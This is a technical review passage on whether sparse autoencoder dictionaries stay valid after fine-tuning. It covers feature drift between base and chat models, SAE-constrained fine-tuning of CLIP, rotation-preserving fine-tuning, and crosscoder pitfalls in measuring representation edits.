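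This may matter for Gemma. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examined Gemma Scope 2, which includes Chopra's SAEs. The SAEs typically left a share of variance unexplained outside the dominant direction that was 2.1 times the share they left unexplained overall. By the paper's formula, about half of the variance lies along that direction.

A simple control would help interpret the SAE score. Chopra could add random noise to the original activations until their cosine fell to 0.960, then measure the SAE score. If it also fell to about 0.56, the MultiNLI result would not be evidence of a change specific to fine-tuning.

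Chopra also looked for the features that fine-tuning disturbs most by moving the original activations along the main directions of change and listing the features that switched most often. The MultiNLI list at layer 22 had only ten entries, and four of them were features for code, although the task involves no programming.

Chopra's method takes the top ten features for each direction it flags as unusual. For the safety task, it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, giving counts of 30 and 10 switched features. Chopra suggests that safety training acts unusually early in the model, but these counts reflect the number of flagged directions, not the number of features that changed.

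### Dictionaries that transfer

Other researchers found that an SAE often still works after the model has undergone much more extensive training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, inserted an SAE for the middle layer of Mistral-7B into the chat-tuned version of the model. The chat model's loss was 1.70 without an SAE, 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model, and 1.80 with the base model's SAE. The base model's SAE captured less of the variation in activations (60.9% against 69.2%), but this barely affected the chat model's predictions.

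The result had two exceptions. The old SAE failed on tokens with unusually large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text, so the researchers excluded these tokens, which make up less than 1% of the total. SAEs also did not transfer between the base and chat models of the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights differ more than usual.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed OrtSAE, is the most useful study for reconciling these findings with Chopra's. It tested six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families at three depths. SAEs trained on the base models reconstructed the chat models' activations about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models did.

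They then selected the tokens on which the base and chat models differed most, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 features active per token in each model, the models shared roughly 18 to 67. Yet the SAE's error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so it captured part of what had changed. An SAE can therefore fit a tuned model fairly well even when many of the active features differ from those in the base model.

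Some of these switches could be threshold effects, but Galichin and colleagues also found a change that affects behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, they picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them into one direction. Removing this direction reduced the share of safe answers from 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built the same way from the base model's activations reduced it only to about 70%, and the two sets had just 5 features in common. Chat training had evidently given existing features a new role.

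Training on a narrow task may change fewer features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and measured how SAE features at layer 25 changed. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Accuracy in mathematics dropped quickly when the researchers switched off the most-changed features, but not when they switched off random ones.

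Features outside those 100 still accounted for three quarters of the change. The random control is also weak, because most features in a large dictionary are rarely active and switching them off does little. Features that are equally active on mathematics but did not change would be a better comparison.

An editor might be able to predict which features fine-tuning will change most. When Zhang and colleagues put worked solutions in the prompt instead of training on them, 57 of the 100 features that changed most were also among the 100 that later changed most in training. If an edited feature were among those that changed most with the prompt, the editor would have reason to measure it again after training.

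The angles between features may also affect which features change. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an explanation in which fine-tuning that strengthens one feature also strengthens others that overlap with it. If this is right, separating two features could reduce how much later training on data involving only one of them changes the other.

### Layer, metric and amount of training

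Part of the disagreement is about layer depth. Chopra's SAE scores were lowest at layer 22 of 26 in every task, while Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared SAEs for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In the tuned model, the two sets of SAEs worked almost equally well at five layers, but not at the deepest layer tested.

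The choice of metric probably matters more. Kissane and colleagues measured reconstruction and the model's loss, which barely change if the SAE replaces one weak feature with another that fits equally well, whereas Chopra's score drops whenever this happens. Galichin and colleagues found both patterns in the same models.

The amount of training can't explain the disagreement by itself. More training did lower Chopra's MultiNLI score at layer 22, which fell to 0.740 after 400 examples and to 0.557 after 2,000. But chat models usually receive far more training than this, and their old SAEs still reconstruct their activations fairly well. Applying all of these measures to the same models, layers and training checkpoints would show how much each factor contributes.

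Enough training can make a dictionary outdated. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed models over five generations of training on their own output. The original SAEs fitted each generation worse than the one before, and the representations changed more in deeper layers.

### Fine-tuning CLIP with a frozen dictionary

One way to keep an old dictionary usable is to penalize changes that it can't describe. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, did this while training CLIP's image network to classify ImageNet photographs. They first trained an SAE with 2,048 features, 16 of them active per image, on the original network's output. They then froze it and minimized

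L = L_task + λ₁ ‖Δx − D Δf‖² + λ₂ (1/p) Σ |f′ₖ|

Here Δx is the change in an image's representation since the start of training, Δf is the change in its feature strengths, f′ₖ is the new strength of feature k, and p is the number of features. The sum covers only features that were inactive on that image in the original network.

The first penalty requires the change in the representation to match a change in the strengths of existing features. The second discourages new features from firing, which also keeps the old ones in use because 16 features are always active. The network can still change how strongly the old features fire.

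The table compares this method, SAE-FT, with plain fine-tuning and two other ways of limiting change: weight averaging, which mixes the original and tuned weights, and a distance penalty, λ‖Δx‖². The "altered images" column gives the average accuracy on four other test sets, including sketches and photographs that models often misclassify. Unexplained variance is 1 minus the explained variance.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Altered images | Unexplained variance, old SAE | Features kept | Similarity of relations |
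|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Weight averaging | 81.7% | 64.4% | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Distance penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

After plain fine-tuning, the old SAE's reconstruction error was 1.28, which is larger than the error from always guessing the average representation. This is much worse than in the chat models, possibly because the researchers trained for ten passes through ImageNet and applied the SAE to the network's final output.

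The last column is the most relevant to relational edits. It gives the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the original and tuned networks. Let K be the table of inner products between every pair of images in the original network, after subtracting the mean representation, and K′ the same table in the tuned one. Then

CKA = Σ Kᵢⱼ K′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ K′ᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so it is 1 if training only rotates or rescales the whole set. Plain fine-tuning lowered it to 0.40. Ordinary training can therefore unintentionally cause extensive changes in the relations among a model's representations.

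The distance penalty gave a CKA of 1.00 but kept only 0.67 of the active features. This is good evidence that the set of active features can change while the relations among representations stay nearly the same, as in the threshold example.

SAE-FT and the distance penalty both prevented most of the damage. Their accuracy on altered images differed by 0.1 points, no more than the variation between training runs. SAE-FT did better on photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, scoring 38.1 against 34.7 on a measure that weights all species equally. Its results also depended on the SAE. Accuracy on one altered test set fell from 52.6% to 46.3% when the SAE used 32 active features instead of 16 and the penalty was not readjusted.

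The old SAE's error is low after SAE-FT partly because the first penalty directly limits changes in that error. It penalizes Δx − D Δf, which equals the SAE's error after training minus its error before. *From Weights to Features* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, using a frozen SAE to measure and limit changes in feature strengths as a model learns a series of tasks.

### Protecting the strongest directions in each weight matrix

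*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) protects the weights instead of the activations and doesn't use an SAE. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into a list of input directions. The matrix sends each one to its own output direction, with a certain amount of stretch. Let the columns of V be the 768 input directions with the most stretch, and the columns of U their output directions. The method adds a penalty to the training loss for each selected matrix:

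λ ‖Uᵀ (W − W₀) V‖²

where W₀ is the original matrix. This discourages changes in how the 768 strongest inputs map to the 768 strongest outputs, and leaves the rest of the matrix free to change.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six others that cover knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness. The table gives average scores.

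| Model | Math: original | Math: plain | Math: protected | Other: original | Other: plain | Other: protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 | 37.8 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.7 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 |

Protection recovered about half of the loss outside mathematics in the larger Qwen model and about a quarter in the smaller one. Llama had no loss to recover. These benefits are modest, but protection did not lower the average mathematics score. The advantage persisted through a further stage of reinforcement learning, after which the protected models had the highest average scores outside mathematics.

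Despite its name, the method does not directly prevent every rotation. Suppose a matrix doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and the method protects only the first. If training changes the matrix's output for (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (2, 0.5), the output turns by 14 degrees but the penalty remains zero. In practice, however, the researchers measured less rotation in the strongest directions, and the models' average activations stayed closer to the originals.

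SAE-FT and the rotation penalty both preserve geometry that the model already had, and neither study tested whether an edited geometry survives. To protect an edit, either method would have to use the edited model as its reference, because a penalty for departing from the original model would push against the edit. Even then, the rotation penalty might not cover the edit. A small change in the angle between the features for two months could lie mostly outside the 768 strongest directions, where training can reverse it without penalty.

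### Choosing an SAE to measure the edit

Once an edited model has been fine-tuned, the editor has to choose which SAE to use to check the edit. The old SAE can't reveal a change in the angles between features. Good reconstruction, as in BLOCK-EM's check, is weak evidence that the old SAE's features still mean the same thing.

The angles between features in a new SAE can differ from those in the old one for reasons unrelated to the edit, including the random seed. Suppose an edit lowered the cosine between two features from 0.6 to 0.1, and a new SAE trained after fine-tuning puts it at 0.3. Fine-tuning may have partly reversed the edit, but the rise is no evidence of this if SAEs trained with different seeds before fine-tuning already gave values from 0.05 to 0.35.

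How much the feature dictionary changes also depends on the data used to train the SAE. *Multimodal Model Diffing* (2026) compared the decoder directions of SAEs for a model that handles text and images with those of an SAE for the underlying language model. The multimodal model's SAEs stayed closely aligned with the language model's SAE at every layer when trained on text, but diverged from it in the early layers when trained on images.

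Lower reconstruction error doesn't make the new SAE the right choice either. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had lower average reconstruction error than SAEs for the base models but were far less useful for detecting machine-written text. The models differed as well as the SAEs, so the SAEs alone may not explain the gap in detection.

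Training the old SAE a little further is a compromise that makes it easier to match features before and after fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues needed 5 million tokens to adapt their Mistral SAE, compared with 800 million to train one from scratch, and the two SAEs reconstructed activations about equally well. But *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* found that adaptation restored most of the reconstruction quality without fully restoring the usefulness of individual features. Classifiers using only the few most informative features remained less accurate, while those using all the features did not.

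A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. In the version that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) sets out, each feature has a single strength but a separate decoder direction for each model:

x̂_before = D_before z

x̂_after = D_after z

Comparing the cosine between two features across the two decoders can mislead an editor. Both decoders share the same strengths z, so a change in when a feature fires can look like a change in angle. Suppose "Christmas" and "December" have perpendicular directions of equal length, and after fine-tuning the model also activates "December" whenever a text mentions Christmas. The crosscoder can represent this by setting the "Christmas" direction in the fine-tuned model's decoder to the sum of the two original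 directions. The cosine between "Christmas" and "December" would then rise from 0 to 0.71, although neither direction in the model had moved.

Crosscoders can also create apparent differences between models. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, features that seemed to belong to only one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones. A toy crosscoder with 1,024 entries for 700 known factors showed the same gap, but one with 4,096 entries for 450 factors did not. Dictionary size can therefore affect the comparison.

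A fairer test would give an edited model and an unedited copy the same later training, and would train several SAEs with different seeds on each model before and after that training, using the same text. If the angle between the edited features changed only in the edited model, and by more than it varied between seeds, the later training probably altered the edit. The editor could also compare the distances between the concepts' average activations. These distances don't depend on the choice of dictionary, but they reflect feature strengths as well as angles.
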